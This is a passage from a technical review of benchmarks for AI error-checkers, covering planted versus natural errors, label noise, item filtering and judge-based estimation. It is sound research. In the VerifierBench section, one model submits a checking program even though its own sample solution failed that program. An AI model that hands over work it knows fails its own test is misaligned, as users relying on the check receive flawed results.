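However, the mixed pair didn't find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4. The gain may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer of this material, and Song says the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Gemini 2.5 Flash was as different from Claude as the others were, but it scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own documents. The reviewers did find partly different errors. Of the errors found by Claude or the other model, 41.2% were found by both.

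The errors were planted rather than made by Claude during the task, so this is a poor test of whether a model overlooks its own mistakes. That concern is the usual reason for wanting a second model. A test with natural errors might show a larger advantage for the mixed pair.

Song also discloses serious gaps in the same-model half of the data. The 360 Claude reviews exist only as files that a Claude session transcribed, with no raw output. In several runs, all 30 files have the same timestamp. In one run, 92% of the findings appear word for word in the script that wrote the files, so nobody can confirm that a reviewer produced them. Song excluded that run and describes the remaining Claude records as "unverified rather than known to be clean".

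Song also excluded 14 reviews by other models that had crashed, timed out or returned unreadable output. The original scoring had treated them as reviews that found nothing, which made those models look worse. Reviewing in a fresh session had earlier appeared clearly better than reviewing in the original conversation. With the exclusions, the difference shrank to 1.5 points on a score that combines recall and precision, and was no longer significant.

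The 14-point advantage of the mixed pair depends on the same unverified records, because its baseline consists entirely of Claude reviews. If some of those weren't genuine, the 42.7% could be too low or too high. The result justifies repeating the experiment with proper logs, and it isn't the only support for the idea that a second model helps.

### Flaws written by experts and by models

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five datasets in which experts have confirmed the errors in each flawed solution. The flaws come from different sources, so the collection as a whole can't be classed as either natural or planted.

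| Dataset | Material | Where the flawed work came from |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Medical exam questions | Models' answers to adversarially selected questions, annotated by experts |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Graduate-level science questions | Experts wrote the flawed solutions |
| Modified TheoremQA | Questions that apply theorems | Models wrote both the correct and the flawed solutions |
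| Python650 | Programming problems | Models wrote arguments for and against proposed programs |
| CELS | Law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban | Models wrote four solutions per question, and experts marked each sentence |

Recchia and colleagues obtained flawed answers in two main ways. They either selected questions adversarially and kept the faulty answers, or prompted a model to introduce a flaw, which people then reviewed and sometimes rewrote. The first method produces errors close to natural ones, though the choice of questions makes them unrepresentative. The second produces planted errors, as in GPQA, but the GPQA flaws were planted by people who know where students and colleagues go wrong, and those flaws may include errors that models seldom make.

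A verifier first says whether a solution is correct or flawed, and then has to identify any error. Another model scores this second step by comparing the verifier's explanation with the expert's description. One part of Python650 contains only arguments that reach the correct verdict on a program but misidentify its fault, so a verifier that checks only the conclusion fails.

Recchia and colleagues tested eight models, the newest of which were o3, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, all from 2025. Performance varied enough between models and datasets that researchers can pair a model that does badly on a dataset with one that does better, and study how the weaker model checks the stronger one. The collection is probably more useful for such experiments than for ranking current verifiers.

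### Programs that reject valid work

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has agents write a program to check the work, whereas in the benchmarks described above the verifier reads the work and gives an opinion. An agent gets the same instructions and software environment as someone doing the task, and its program must pass every valid solution and fail every invalid one. The 222 tasks involve calling software tools correctly, changing the state of a system such as a bank's records, or fixing bugs in code.

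A set of 4,993 hidden test cases then measures how good the program is. Of these, 1,566 are valid, including 504 that reach the goal by a different route from the reference solution. The invalid cases consist of 2,629 ordinary errors, such as partial or nearly right solutions, and 798 deliberate attacks, such as faked success messages. Yin and colleagues made most of the invalid cases by altering solutions, so these are planted errors. The surprising result, however, came from the valid variants.

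All 19 models wrote programs that were better at rejecting invalid work than at accepting valid work. Depending on the model, the programs accepted 21% to 70% of valid work and rejected 79% to 96% of invalid work. GPT-6-astra's programs did best overall, at 67% and 95%. Most language-model judges have the opposite problem and accept too much invalid work.

The false rejections were concentrated in a minority of useless programs. In the records of nine models that Yin and colleagues analyzed, programs that rejected every test case for their task produced 88% to 96% of all false rejections. These programs also inflate the detection rate, because a program that rejects everything catches every error. Suppose that a quarter of a model's programs reject everything, and that the others accept 90% of valid work and reject 80% of invalid work. The averages would be 67.5% and 85%, close to Claude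 Opus 4.8's actual 67.7% and 86.3%. Someone reading those averages would think that the programs miss 15% of invalid work, when the ones that are any use miss 20%. (The split is invented, so it shows how such averages can arise and not what Claude's programs did.)

GPT-6-astra wrote one program to check whether an agent had handled a bank customer's request correctly. The program's list of permitted operations left out a harmless query about the customer's past disputes. All nine valid solutions used the query, so the program rejected them all. GPT-6-astra had tested the program on its own sample solution, which didn't use the query. The sample also failed the check, and GPT-6-astra submitted the program after noting that the test was incomplete.

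When the same model writes a check and the tests for it, both can share a mistaken assumption, much as a generator and a verifier can. Confirming that at least one valid solution passes would expose a check that rejects everything, but not one that accepts only its author's way of doing the task. Yin and colleagues therefore recommend also testing other solutions that the task permits.

They also audited the benchmarks that supplied their tasks and dropped 45 of 267 tasks because the original checks were faulty. The dropped tasks included all 37 from Terminal-Bench, 35 of them because its checker counted skipped tests as passed.

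### Do planted errors stand in for natural ones?

Planted errors are a good substitute for the natural errors that verifiers meet in use if verifiers find both about equally often. There is little evidence on whether they do, and it is mixed.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested whether verifiers can spot false citations, which language models often produce. An audit of the 4,841 papers accepted at the 2025 NeurIPS conference had found 53 with fabricated references. The benchmark has 2,526 references, of which 1,036 are genuine. Most of the false ones are genuine references with a field altered. Of the rest, models invented some, people crafted some to evade particular checks, and 108 are fabricated citations from real papers.

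The method used to plant an error was a poor predictor of how hard the error was to catch. Altering a field produced some of the easiest errors, such as an identifier that leads nowhere, which most models nearly always caught. It also produced one of the hardest, an author list swapped with another paper's. Titles that differ from a real one by a word or two were about as hard. GPT-5.1 caught at least 74% of the errors in each of nine of the eleven main types, but did worse on swapped author lists and slightly altered titles. A verifier can catch these two types only if it knows the exact record or looks it up.

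The real fabrications usually had several defects each, while the altered references seldom did, so the natural errors should be easier to catch here. If a verifier has an independent 50% chance of noticing each defect, it catches a reference with one defect 50% of the time and a reference with three 88% of the time. Planting errors therefore probably makes verifiers look worse than they are in this case, but the 108 real fabrications are too few, and too concentrated in a few types, to show by how much.

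The proportion of errors misleads in the other direction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of the false citations in the main test set and wrongly flagged 16% of the genuine ones. Just over half of that set is false, so 87% of its flags were correct. At a more realistic rate of 2% false citations, the same two rates mean that only about 10% of its flags would be correct:

0.02 × 0.916 / (0.02 × 0.916 + 0.98 × 0.161) = 0.10

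The verifier and the errors are unchanged, but an editor would now have to check ten flagged references to find a false one.

Weng and Huang (2026), in *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, show more directly what happens when the errors in a test differ from those in use. Their verifiers watch a video and judge statements about it. In one test, an object moves among three shuffled cups, and the verifier compares a true account of its path with a false one. The video plainly shows where the object starts, and when the false account named the wrong starting cup, the models that met the test's criteria preferred the true account 85% to 96% of the time. When the false account was wrong only between the start and finish, they preferred the true one 46% to 58% of the time, about the same as guessing.

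Letting the models write out their reasoning mostly fixed this when the frames showed each move clearly. A harder version paired the same two accounts with two videos, with each account true of only one video. With reasoning, three of four models went from getting both videos right less than 10% of the time to 70% or more. On 400 natural videos, where the models first had to find the relevant moment, reasoning did not significantly improve results.

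The natural videos also came with two kinds of false statement. For a question about how visible some jars were when a phone first appeared, the false statement could be either a denial that a phone ever appeared or a wrong description of how visible the jars were. Models that describe videos mostly make the second kind of mistake. A verifier chosen for its accuracy on denials was 8.9 points less accurate on wrong details than one chosen for its accuracy on wrong details. When used to pick the best of a generator's answers, the verifier chosen on denials also raised accuracy only about half as much as the other verifier did.

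The study planted both kinds of statement, so it doesn't compare planted errors with natural ones. It suggests that how closely an error resembles the generator's own mistakes matters more than whether somebody planted it. Planted errors that resemble those mistakes can be a good substitute for natural ones, but finding out what mistakes the generator makes requires collecting natural errors first.

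### How 99% and a poor score can both be true

Verifiers look much worse on errors that real authors made in research papers than on CRED. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* used 91 errors from 83 published papers, all serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The best model, o3, found 21% of them, and only 6% of the errors it reported matched one of the 91. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used mathematics papers that their authors later corrected. Two verifiers each missed roughly 40% of the known errors even with eight attempts. The economist Alexis Akira Toda gave several models four published theory papers with errors that Toda had helped to identify or correct. No model located a true error without substantial human guidance, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026).

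The age of the models explains part of the contrast. o3 is from April 2025, when the best recall on CRED was also low. Its 21% is closer to the 30% that early reasoning models scored on CRED than to the 99% of July 2026, and a current model would presumably do better on the same 91 errors. But the results on mathematics and economic theory are from 2026, so age can't explain all of it.

Selection probably explains more. Authors, referees and usually some readers have already missed an error that remains in a published paper, while a planted error hasn't been through that screening. Suppose researchers make 1,000 errors, of which 985 are easy to spot and 15 are hard, and a verifier catches all the easy ones and 5 of the hard ones.

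| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Caught by the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone checks | 985 | 15 | 990 of 1,000 (99%) |
| After authors and referees have checked | 10 | 15 | 15 of 25 (60%) |

If authors and referees remove all but 10 of the easy errors and none of the hard ones, the same verifier's detection rate falls from 99% to 60%. These numbers are invented, but the rate falls whenever earlier checks remove the errors that the verifier would have found. A benchmark of planted errors resembles the first row, while work that has been reviewed, or that a strong model has already checked for itself, resembles the second.

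Planted errors are also limited to the kinds that their creators thought of. CRED measures detection of the kinds of error in its codebook, but a paper can contain other kinds. An inserted error is also more likely than a natural one to conflict with the work around it. If someone changes a number in the text, it may no longer match the table, and a verifier can notice the mismatch without understanding the research.

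Scores on natural errors are biased in the opposite direction. The known errors in a published paper are only those that someone noticed and corrected, so a verifier that reports a different, genuine error gets no credit for it and loses precision. The 6% precision of o3 is therefore a minimum, although the papers would need to contain a great many undiscovered errors for its true precision to be good. Toda's four papers are also too few to give a reliable detection rate.

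Litvak suggests correcting planted-error scores by estimating how common each kind of error is in real papers. If a verifier catches half of the planted errors of some kind and finds 20 errors of that kind in a sample of real papers, the sample probably contains about 40. Repeating this for every kind gives the weights for an average score that reflects real papers. The method fails for errors that no system can find, such as Litvak's seven omissions, because any number of them could be present. It also assumes that the verifier catches natural errors of a given kind as often as planted ones. Checking that assumption would require papers from one field with both natural and planted errors, and experts to judge which of the verifier's other findings were real.

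## Labels, choice of items and scoring

A benchmark measures a detection rate on answers marked wrong, but some of those answers may be right, because answer keys and experts make mistakes. Researchers also choose which answers to include, sometimes by looking at what verifiers missed. Mislabeled answers and this selection both matter more when the generator is strong, because it makes few real errors.

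### When a perfect verifier scores 72%

Suppose a generator gets 950 of 1,000 problems right, and 2% of the labels are wrong for both right and wrong answers. The benchmark then marks 19 right answers as wrong and one wrong answer as right. Of the 68 answers marked wrong, only 49 are actually wrong. A verifier that never makes a mistake rejects those 49 and accepts the other 19, so its measured rate of catching wrong answers is 49/68, or 72%, instead of 100%. Its measured rate of accepting right answers barely changes (931 of 932).

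The same 2% does very different damage depending on the generator:

| Generator's accuracy | Answers marked wrong, of 1,000 | Of these, really wrong | Detection rate of a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 490 | 98% |
| 80% | 212 | 196 | 92% |
| 95% | 68 | 49 | 72% |
| 99% | about 30 | about 10 | 33% |

Label noise would have to be far worse than this to produce the fall in Zhou and colleagues' grid. Assuming the verifier accepts 95% of right answers, a true detection rate of 68% would be measured as 17% only if about four in five of the strong model's answers labelled wrong were actually right.

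For a verifier with detection rate *d* and acceptance rate *a*, if a share *w* of the answers marked wrong is really right, the measured detection rate is

(1 − *w*)*d* + *w*(1 − *a*)

In the example, *w* is 19/68. Two verifiers that both accept 95% of right answers and catch 80% and 60% of real errors would score 59% and 45%, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 14. The second term raises a verifier's score when it rejects more right answers. A verifier that catches 80% of real errors but rejects half of all right answers would score 72%, the same as a perfect verifier.

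Anyone who knows *w* can solve the formula for *d*. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the equivalent correction for a model's accuracy when human graders make mistakes. The simplest way to find *w* is for experts to recheck the answers marked wrong. In this example, they would recheck 68 answers instead of 1,000 and find 19 of the 20 bad labels.

Some benchmarks have error rates well above 2%. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions are wrong, as are about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a set of mathematical solutions marked step by step. Labels from a program that compares final answers can be even less accurate. In one audit of 226,000 responses that such programs had rejected, 38.5% were correct. Most of these had been rejected because their language, format or notation differed from the reference answer.

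Label noise matters less when the model under test makes many mistakes. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) had a second model label 1,065 items independently, and it disagreed with the official label on 37 of them. The model under test made about 140 errors, only 15 of them on those items. If its accuracy rose from 87% to 98% and the same 15 errors remained, they would be most of its errors.

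### Mislabeled formalizations

In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) tested verifiers on deciding whether a Lean statement matches the mathematics it is supposed to express, a task that arose with OpenAI's manuscripts. In their own verifier, language models compare the two statements, one program tests the formula at sample points, and another looks for empty statements, such as those with contradictory assumptions.

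The Beyond Compilation test set has 245 graduate-level items labeled correct. The combined verifier flagged 38% of them, which would all be false alarms if the labels were right. Expert review found real defects in 61 of the items, and excluding those items lowers the false alarm rate to just under 20%. The verifier also accepted three items labeled incorrect, two of which the experts would relabel as correct.

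Of the 61 defects, 18 are bad translations and 43 are errors in the original mathematical statement. In one of the 43, a single constant *C* is supposed to bound an error by *C*|*z*|^(*m*+1) for every *m* and every *z* in the unit disk. For the function e^*z* with *m* = 1, this becomes |*z*| ≤ *C*|*z*|², so *C* must be at least 1/|*z*|, and no constant is large enough as *z* approaches zero. The Lean version is an accurate translation of this false claim. Every language-model judge in the study accepted it, and only the test at sample points flagged it.

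Whether those judges missed an error depends on what the label means. If "correct" means a faithful translation, the judges were right and about 7% of the labels are wrong. If it means a statement worth trying to prove, the judges were wrong, and about 25% of the labels are wrong too. Benchmark designers need to define the label before anyone marks an item. They also need to define labels for where an error occurs. In 37 of 88 agent runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, the first departure that led to the failure came before the step that people had labeled decisive, which is defined as the step whose correction would have prevented the failure.

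The review has its own bias, because it concentrated on items where the verifier and the label disagreed. Such a review can only raise the verifier's score, since nobody would have looked at items where both were wrong. Experts should therefore also check a random sample of items where the two agree.

### Finding bad labels in judge benchmarks

JudgeBench and RewardBench contain bad labels too. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for them by collecting answers from 114 models to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks. Models that are better overall usually agree with a label more often. For each item, Land and Bikel fitted two curves relating agreement to ability, one in which an ideal model always agrees with the label and one in which it never does. The second curve fitted better for 874 items.

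Of those 874 items, 81% were mislabeled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the other items. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% were mislabeled. GPT-5.4 judged the items using other strong models' opinions, so these percentages partly measure how well models agree with one another. A much simpler method ranked items by how many of the ten best models rejected the label, and 91.5% of its top 200 were mislabeled.

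Planting errors produced some of the bad labels. One benchmark pairs a sound answer that was required to be short with a detailed answer containing a planted flaw, and always labels the short one better. This label is sometimes wrong, because the short answer leaves out so much that the flawed one is more useful.

When strong models agree with each other but not with a label, the label may be wrong, or the models may share an error. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, and automatically changing the labels to match their verdicts would have erased those errors from the benchmark. It is therefore better to ask an expert about a disputed label than to change it because the models disagree with it.

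### Keeping the errors that a verifier missed

A natural way to make a hard benchmark is to run a verifier on many errors and keep the ones it misses. Suppose the verifier misses each of 1,000 errors at random, with probability 0.3. It will miss about 300, and its detection rate on those is zero by construction. If it checks them again, it will miss only about 90, because they are no harder than the other 700.

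Verdicts do vary in this way, but usually by less. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini changed 8% of its verdicts when sampled with ordinary randomness.

Repeated runs separate the errors a verifier always misses from those it misses by chance. Suppose that, out of 1,000 errors, a verifier always misses 125 and misses each of the other 875 with a probability of 0.2. One run gives about 300 misses, but only 42% of them are errors the verifier always misses. If researchers keep only the errors it misses three times in a row, about 132 remain, and the verifier always misses 95% of those.

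A right answer mislabeled as wrong also looks like a persistent miss, because a good verifier will usually accept it on every run. In the first example, 68 answers were marked wrong, but 19 of them were right. A verifier that catches 90% of real errors and accepts 95% of right answers would accept about 5 of the 49 wrong answers and 18 of the 19 right ones. Nearly four-fifths of a benchmark made from these 23 apparent misses would be label errors, and rerunning the verifier would remove few of them.

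*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this effect on ImageNet, a set of labeled photographs whose 50,000 validation images people have relabeled twice. According to the more recent relabeling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Keeping only the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong raises that share to 61%. This filter keeps about a fifth of the mislabeled images and fewer than 2% of the correctly labeled ones. Each time the filter was tightened enough to halve the number of images kept, the share of wrong labels grew by a factor of about 1.4.

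Guo studied image classifiers, which have to name an object and don't judge anyone's work. The arithmetic is the same for verifiers, but the 61% isn't a forecast for them. There is also a reassuring case. The makers of ImageNet-A first kept images that a classifier got wrong, then had people pick out the clear ones. An annotator found wrong labels on about 10% of the result, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. (Its filter also let the classifier choose among only 200 of the 1,000 classes, which Guo found weakens the effect.)

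### The leave-one-out test behind JudgeStressTest

Another way to remove the effect of luck is to choose the items with one set of verifiers and test a different set. If the chosen items were hard only by chance, a verifier not used to choose them would do as well on them as on any others.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) chose test items based on the errors of four judges that decide whether a model's response to a harmful request is itself harmful. The researchers collected 6,642 human labels and drew a balanced set of harmful and harmless responses. JudgeStressTest consists of the 971 responses on which at most one of the four judges agreed with the human label. Those four judges therefore can't average more than 25% accuracy on it, regardless of their skill.

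To test whether the items are also hard for judges not used to select them, the researchers left out one judge at a time and chose items using only the other three. For the three judges whose published figures allow a direct comparison, accuracy was 51–59% on all responses and 17–30% on those that the other three judges all got wrong. If the judges' errors were unrelated, accuracy would have stayed at 51–59%. The selected responses are hard for judges in general, so a new judge of the same kind would probably struggle with them too.

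In this test, a mislabeled item looks the same as a hard one, because a wrong label also makes every judge look wrong. The researchers checked 90 of the labels bought from outside annotators and agreed with 95%. If 5% of the labels in the balanced set of 2,746 were wrong and all of those items passed the filter, they would make up about 14% of JudgeStressTest, which is too few to explain the result.

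A difference in definition could explain more. The annotators counted a response as harmful if it showed an intent to comply, even if its content was useless. A judge trained on another definition would repeatedly disagree with them.

Besides applying the filter, the study saved money by having people label only responses that another automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had called harmful. Every harmless response in the data is therefore one that StrongREJECT misclassified, and the easy refusals are missing. The overall accuracy of 51–59% is fair for these difficult cases, but it underestimates how often the judges are right across everything a model writes.

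### How RankJudge filters its items

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead removed the hardest items. Each item is a pair of conversations about the same document, and one conversation has a single planted flaw. A judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation, finds the turn with the flaw and names the type of flaw. GPT-5.5 wrote 1,200 pairs and also carried out the first three checks, during which it had access to the intended flaw.

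| Step | What it removes | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | | 1,200 |
| Coherence | Plans that conflict with the intended flaw or the document | 1,194 |
| Adherence | Pairs whose flaw is absent, in the wrong turn or not the only one | 1,031 |
| Grounding | Pairs with other claims that the document doesn't support | 821 |
| Disagreement | Pairs that all 21 judges got right or all got wrong | 703 |
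| Human audit | Pairs that people found ambiguous or wrongly labeled | 686 |
| Difficulty | The hardest 5% | 652 |

The audit covered 120 randomly chosen pairs, and 17 had a problem. At that rate, the 583 unaudited pairs would contain about 83 more. The last step removes 34 pairs, so roughly 50 problem pairs probably remain, or about 8% of the final set. The true number could be much lower or higher because the sample was only 120 pairs. Some of the problem pairs have the right winner and are ambiguous only about the type of flaw.

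Tang and colleagues dropped the hardest 5% because the problems found in the audit were concentrated there. They also trained a small model on pairs of different difficulty, and it scored more than twice as high when trained on the easier pairs as when trained on the hardest fifth. They take this as further evidence of bad labels, although a small model may just learn less from hard examples.

Removing pairs on which all the judges agree doesn't affect their ranking, since such pairs can't separate one judge from another, but it can distort a detection rate. A judge that is right on 500 of the 703 remaining pairs scores 71%, but its score on the original 821 could be anywhere from 61% to 75%, depending on whether the judges were all wrong or all right on the 118 removed pairs. If they were all wrong on some correctly labeled pairs, a benchmark of weak verifiers should include those failures.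 An expert could review the unanimous failures with little work, so that the real ones can be kept.

The choice of generator also affected the ranking. GPT-5.5 came second among the judges on pairs it had written and checked itself. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the pairs, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 judges kept almost the same order, so leaving the generator out of the ranking would fix most of the problem.

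### How many labels can a judge replace?

Having a strong judge mark most of the answers can reduce the number of expensive expert labels needed to measure a generator's accuracy. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the generator, its verdicts can at best halve that number.

The judge's verdicts are not enough on their own, because they are biased and the bias differs from one generator to the next. Suppose a judge solves 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions and marks answers by comparing them with its own. Two better generators solve all the questions the judge solves, plus others, and reach 85% and 90%. The judge disagrees with the first on 15% of the questions and with the second on 20%, so it scores them 85% and 80% and ranks the better generator lower.

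A few expert labels can correct this. Let *s* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *t* be 1 if the judge accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. Experts mark *n* answers chosen at random. The judge marks those and so many others that its overall acceptance rate *T* is known almost exactly. If it accepts more of the *n* answers than usual, the sample was probably a lucky one, and the estimate should come down a little:

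estimate = average *s* − *λ*(average *t* − *T*)

The correction is zero on average for any fixed *λ*, so it adds no bias. The variance of the estimate is

(Var(*s*) − 2*λ* Cov(*s*, *t*) + *λ*² Var(*t*)) / *n*

which is smallest when *λ* = Cov(*s*, *t*)/Var(*t*). It then equals

(1 − *ρ*²) Var(*s*) / *n*

where *ρ* is the correlation between labels and verdicts, the same coefficient that Kenton and colleagues used to measure their judge. Without the judge, the variance would be Var(*s*)/*n*. The *n* labels therefore do the work of *n*/(1 − *ρ*²) labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better with the same data.

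The theorem assumes that the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the generator's answers are. Under these assumptions, *ρ*² is at most one half. Let *w* be the share of the generator's answers that are wrong. The judge's verdicts are then wrong on at least *w* of all answers. With that many mistakes, the verdicts are most informative if the judge rejects every wrong answer and an equal number of right ones. Every accepted answer is then certain to be right, and each rejected answer, of which there are 2*w*, has an even chance of being right, with variance 1/4. The average remaining variance is *w*/2, compared with *w*(1 − *w*) without the verdicts. The original variance is 2(1 − *w*) times the remaining variance, so each label used with the judge is worth fewer than two labels used without it.

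Most judges come nowhere near this limit. Take 1,000 expert labels and a generator that is right 95% of the time:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | *ρ*² | Equivalent number of labels | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | | | | 1,000 | ±1.35 points |
| Judge that misses 60% of errors | 95% | 40% | 0.09 | 1,102 | ±1.29 points |
| Best judge that the assumption allows | 94.7% | 100% | 0.47 | 1,900 | ±0.98 points |

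The judge in the middle row gives the correct verdict 92% of the time, yet it reduces the number of labels needed by less than a tenth. If the generator solves everything the judge solves and more, as in the yes-or-no example, the judge accepts every wrong answer. Dorner and colleagues show that each label used with the judge is then worth at most 1.125 labels used without it.

On MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found factors above two only when the best models of 2024 judged Llama-2-7B, a far weaker model. Using the judge's stated probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict raised the factor somewhat, but it stayed below two when Llama-3.1-405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

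The theorem leaves several ways around the limit. If checking is much easier than solving, as with Sudoku, a judge can be more accurate than the generator even if it is worse at solving. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the generator, the limit is four instead of two. The theorem also assumes that experts label randomly chosen answers. They could instead focus on topics where the judge is unreliable, although dividing MMLU by subject rarely raised the factor above two in the study. Finally, the theorem covers only unbiased methods, so a method that makes assumptions about the judge's errors could need fewer labels.

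*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the judge's error rates, which are usually assumed to be known, from a set of answers that people have marked, then uses them to correct the judge's scores. If the judge accepts a share *r* of all answers, the generator's accuracy is (*r* − *m*)/(*a* − *m*), where *a* is the acceptance rate (the share of correct answers the judge accepts) and *m* is the miss rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts).

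Correcting a judge's acceptance rate for its error rates fails badly if those error rates were measured on a weaker generator. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and, as in Zhou and colleagues' grid, misses 32% of a weak model's errors and 83% of a strong model's. If the strong model is right 80% of the time, the judge accepts 88.6% of its answers. Correcting that figure with the weak model's miss rate gives an estimated accuracy of 98% instead of 80%. People therefore have to mark a new set of answers for each new generator.

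In a benchmark of verifiers, labels from a judge can also hide errors that the judge and the verifier share, a problem the theorem doesn't address. Suppose the judge and the verifier under test each miss 40 of 100 wrong answers, including 25 that both miss. The judge marks 60 answers as wrong, and the verifier misses 15 of those. Its measured miss rate is therefore 25% instead of 40%, because the benchmark doesn't count the 25 wrong answers that both missed.

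### A design for measuring cross-model failures

The steps below put these points together, for a benchmark that measures how often one model misses another's errors.

1. Choose about six models from three families, with a stronger and a weaker model in each. Use every model as both generator and verifier, which gives 36 pairings. Six of them are models checking themselves, and these belong in a separate column. Having two models per family makes it possible to tell the effect of family from that of ability.

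2. Collect problems that are new to all the models and have answers that someone can confirm. Let every model attempt each problem many times, and record how often it succeeds. Keep the problems that every model gets right at least once and wrong at least once, so that all generators contribute errors on the same problems. A second, unfiltered sample will show how the verifiers do on each generator's ordinary mix of errors.

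3. Write down what counts as an error before anyone marks anything. Then have experts recheck every answer marked wrong and a random sample of those marked right, without seeing any verifier's verdict. With 100 problems and six generators, there are 600 wrong answers to recheck. At the two and a half hours that a Hard2Verify solution took, this would be 1,500 hours of work, so problems with short, checkable answers are far more practical than proofs.

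4. For each problem, draw one right and one wrong answer from each generator at random. Don't use verdicts from the verifiers under test to choose them. If a harder set is needed, choose it with other verifiers, require a miss on at least three runs, and have an expert look at every survivor. Report results on the full set as well.

5. Run each verifier several times on every answer, in a fresh session and with the same prompt. Keep the raw output, and count crashes and unreadable verdicts separately from acceptances and rejections.

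6. Report the acceptance rate and the detection rate for each of the 36 pairings. An average over generators hides the most useful result, which is how a weak verifier does on the strongest model's errors.

7. Give a confidence interval for every rate. A detection rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points with 100 wrong answers and 5 points with 400. Calculate the intervals by resampling whole problems, because several verdicts on one problem are not independent. By the formula for effective votes, eight verdicts with a correlation of 0.4 are worth about two. Even with correct intervals, about two of the 36 will miss the true value by chance. Compare two generators problem by problem, which is more precise than comparing their averages.

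8. Add new generators and new problems as models improve, and keep some problems private so that they don't end up in training data. In each new edition, rerun a few of the old verifiers on the new items. Without that overlap, nobody can tell whether a lower score means harder errors or a worse verifier. Record the exact version of every model too. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that replacing a judge can change scores even when the answers stay the same, and that a newer release isn't reliably a better judge. Of the upgrades from one model to the next that they tested, only the step from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to a 4-billion-parameter one brought a robust gain.

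## What helps a weak verifier, and by how much

Which remedy helps a weak verifier also indicates why it was weak. If a judge chooses better as soon as it can give finer scores, it was already responding to the errors, but its verdicts were too coarse to reflect them. If it improves only when a stronger model points out the errors, it was probably failing to find them.

### Choosing between attempts

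Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash choose among attempts by much stronger models. Their main test was Terminal-Bench V2, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out from a command line, such as speeding up a slow database query. In an April post, they reported that choosing among five Claude Opus 4.6 runs per task raised the success rate from 81.8% to 86.4%, a gain of about four tasks. In the later paper, which used five GPT-5.5 runs per task, the rate rose from 83.1% to 86.5%, a gain of about three tasks.

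An ordinary judge prints a single score, such as a whole number from 1 to 5. The model behind the judge assigns a probability to every possible score, and the judge prints the most probable one. Suppose the model assigns 60% to a 5 and 40% to a 4 for one attempt, and 80% and 20% for another. Both attempts get a 5. Kwok and colleagues instead average the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, which gives 4.6 and 4.8 and preserves the difference.

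In one pair of runs on the database task, both agents made the query faster, but only one properly confirmed that the new query returned the same results as the old one. Over 100 repetitions, the ordinary judge scored that run higher 12 times and tied the two runs 88 times. The averaged score was higher for the correct run 69 times on the five-point scale and 77 times on a 20-point scale. Breaking the ordinary judge's ties at random would have given about 56 correct choices, so the 20-point score's improvement over that baseline is from 56 to 77. The 20-point score was also higher for the wrong run 23 times, an error the ordinary judge never made.

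Across pairs from the whole benchmark, using 20 score levels instead of the coarsest scale raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. Averaging 16 repetitions instead of using one raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%. The gain from repetition levels off because averaging removes only the random part of a judge's error. Kwok and colleagues also split the judgment into three questions: whether the run meets the requirements, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the log shows signs of failure. Each question alone gave an accuracy of 75.2% to 76.4%, and all three together gave 78.3%.

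Choosing between two attempts at the same task can work even when judging a single attempt fails, because the task affects both scores equally. Suppose a judge's score is the sum of a part that depends only on the task (standard deviation 2 points), a 1-point bonus if the attempt is right, and random noise (standard deviation 1 point). With the best single cutoff for accepting attempts, the judge has a balanced accuracy of 59%, because a wrong attempt at one task often outscores a right attempt at another. If it compares a right and a wrong attempt at the same task, the task part cancels and it picks the right one 76% of the time. Without the task part, the single cutoff would reach 69%. The rest of the gain, from 69% to 76%, comes from the guarantee that exactly one attempt in each pair is right.

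A verifier that chooses among several attempts returns one even when all of them are wrong. In the GPT-5.5 test, all five runs failed on 7.9% of the tasks, and Gemini chose a failed run over a successful one on another 5.6%. The user can't tell from the choice which tasks these were. The gain from choosing also depends on the pool of attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, Gemini chose among one run from each of three models and reached 78.2%, compared with 76.8% for always using the best of the three models.

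### Weighting many weak verifiers

Another verifier may supply information that a judge lacks, which finer scores can't do. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) combined 33 reward models and judges in a system called Weaver. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and Weaver picked one.

| How the answer was picked | Average of four benchmarks | GPQA Diamond |
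|---|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% | 42.9% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% | 47.4% |
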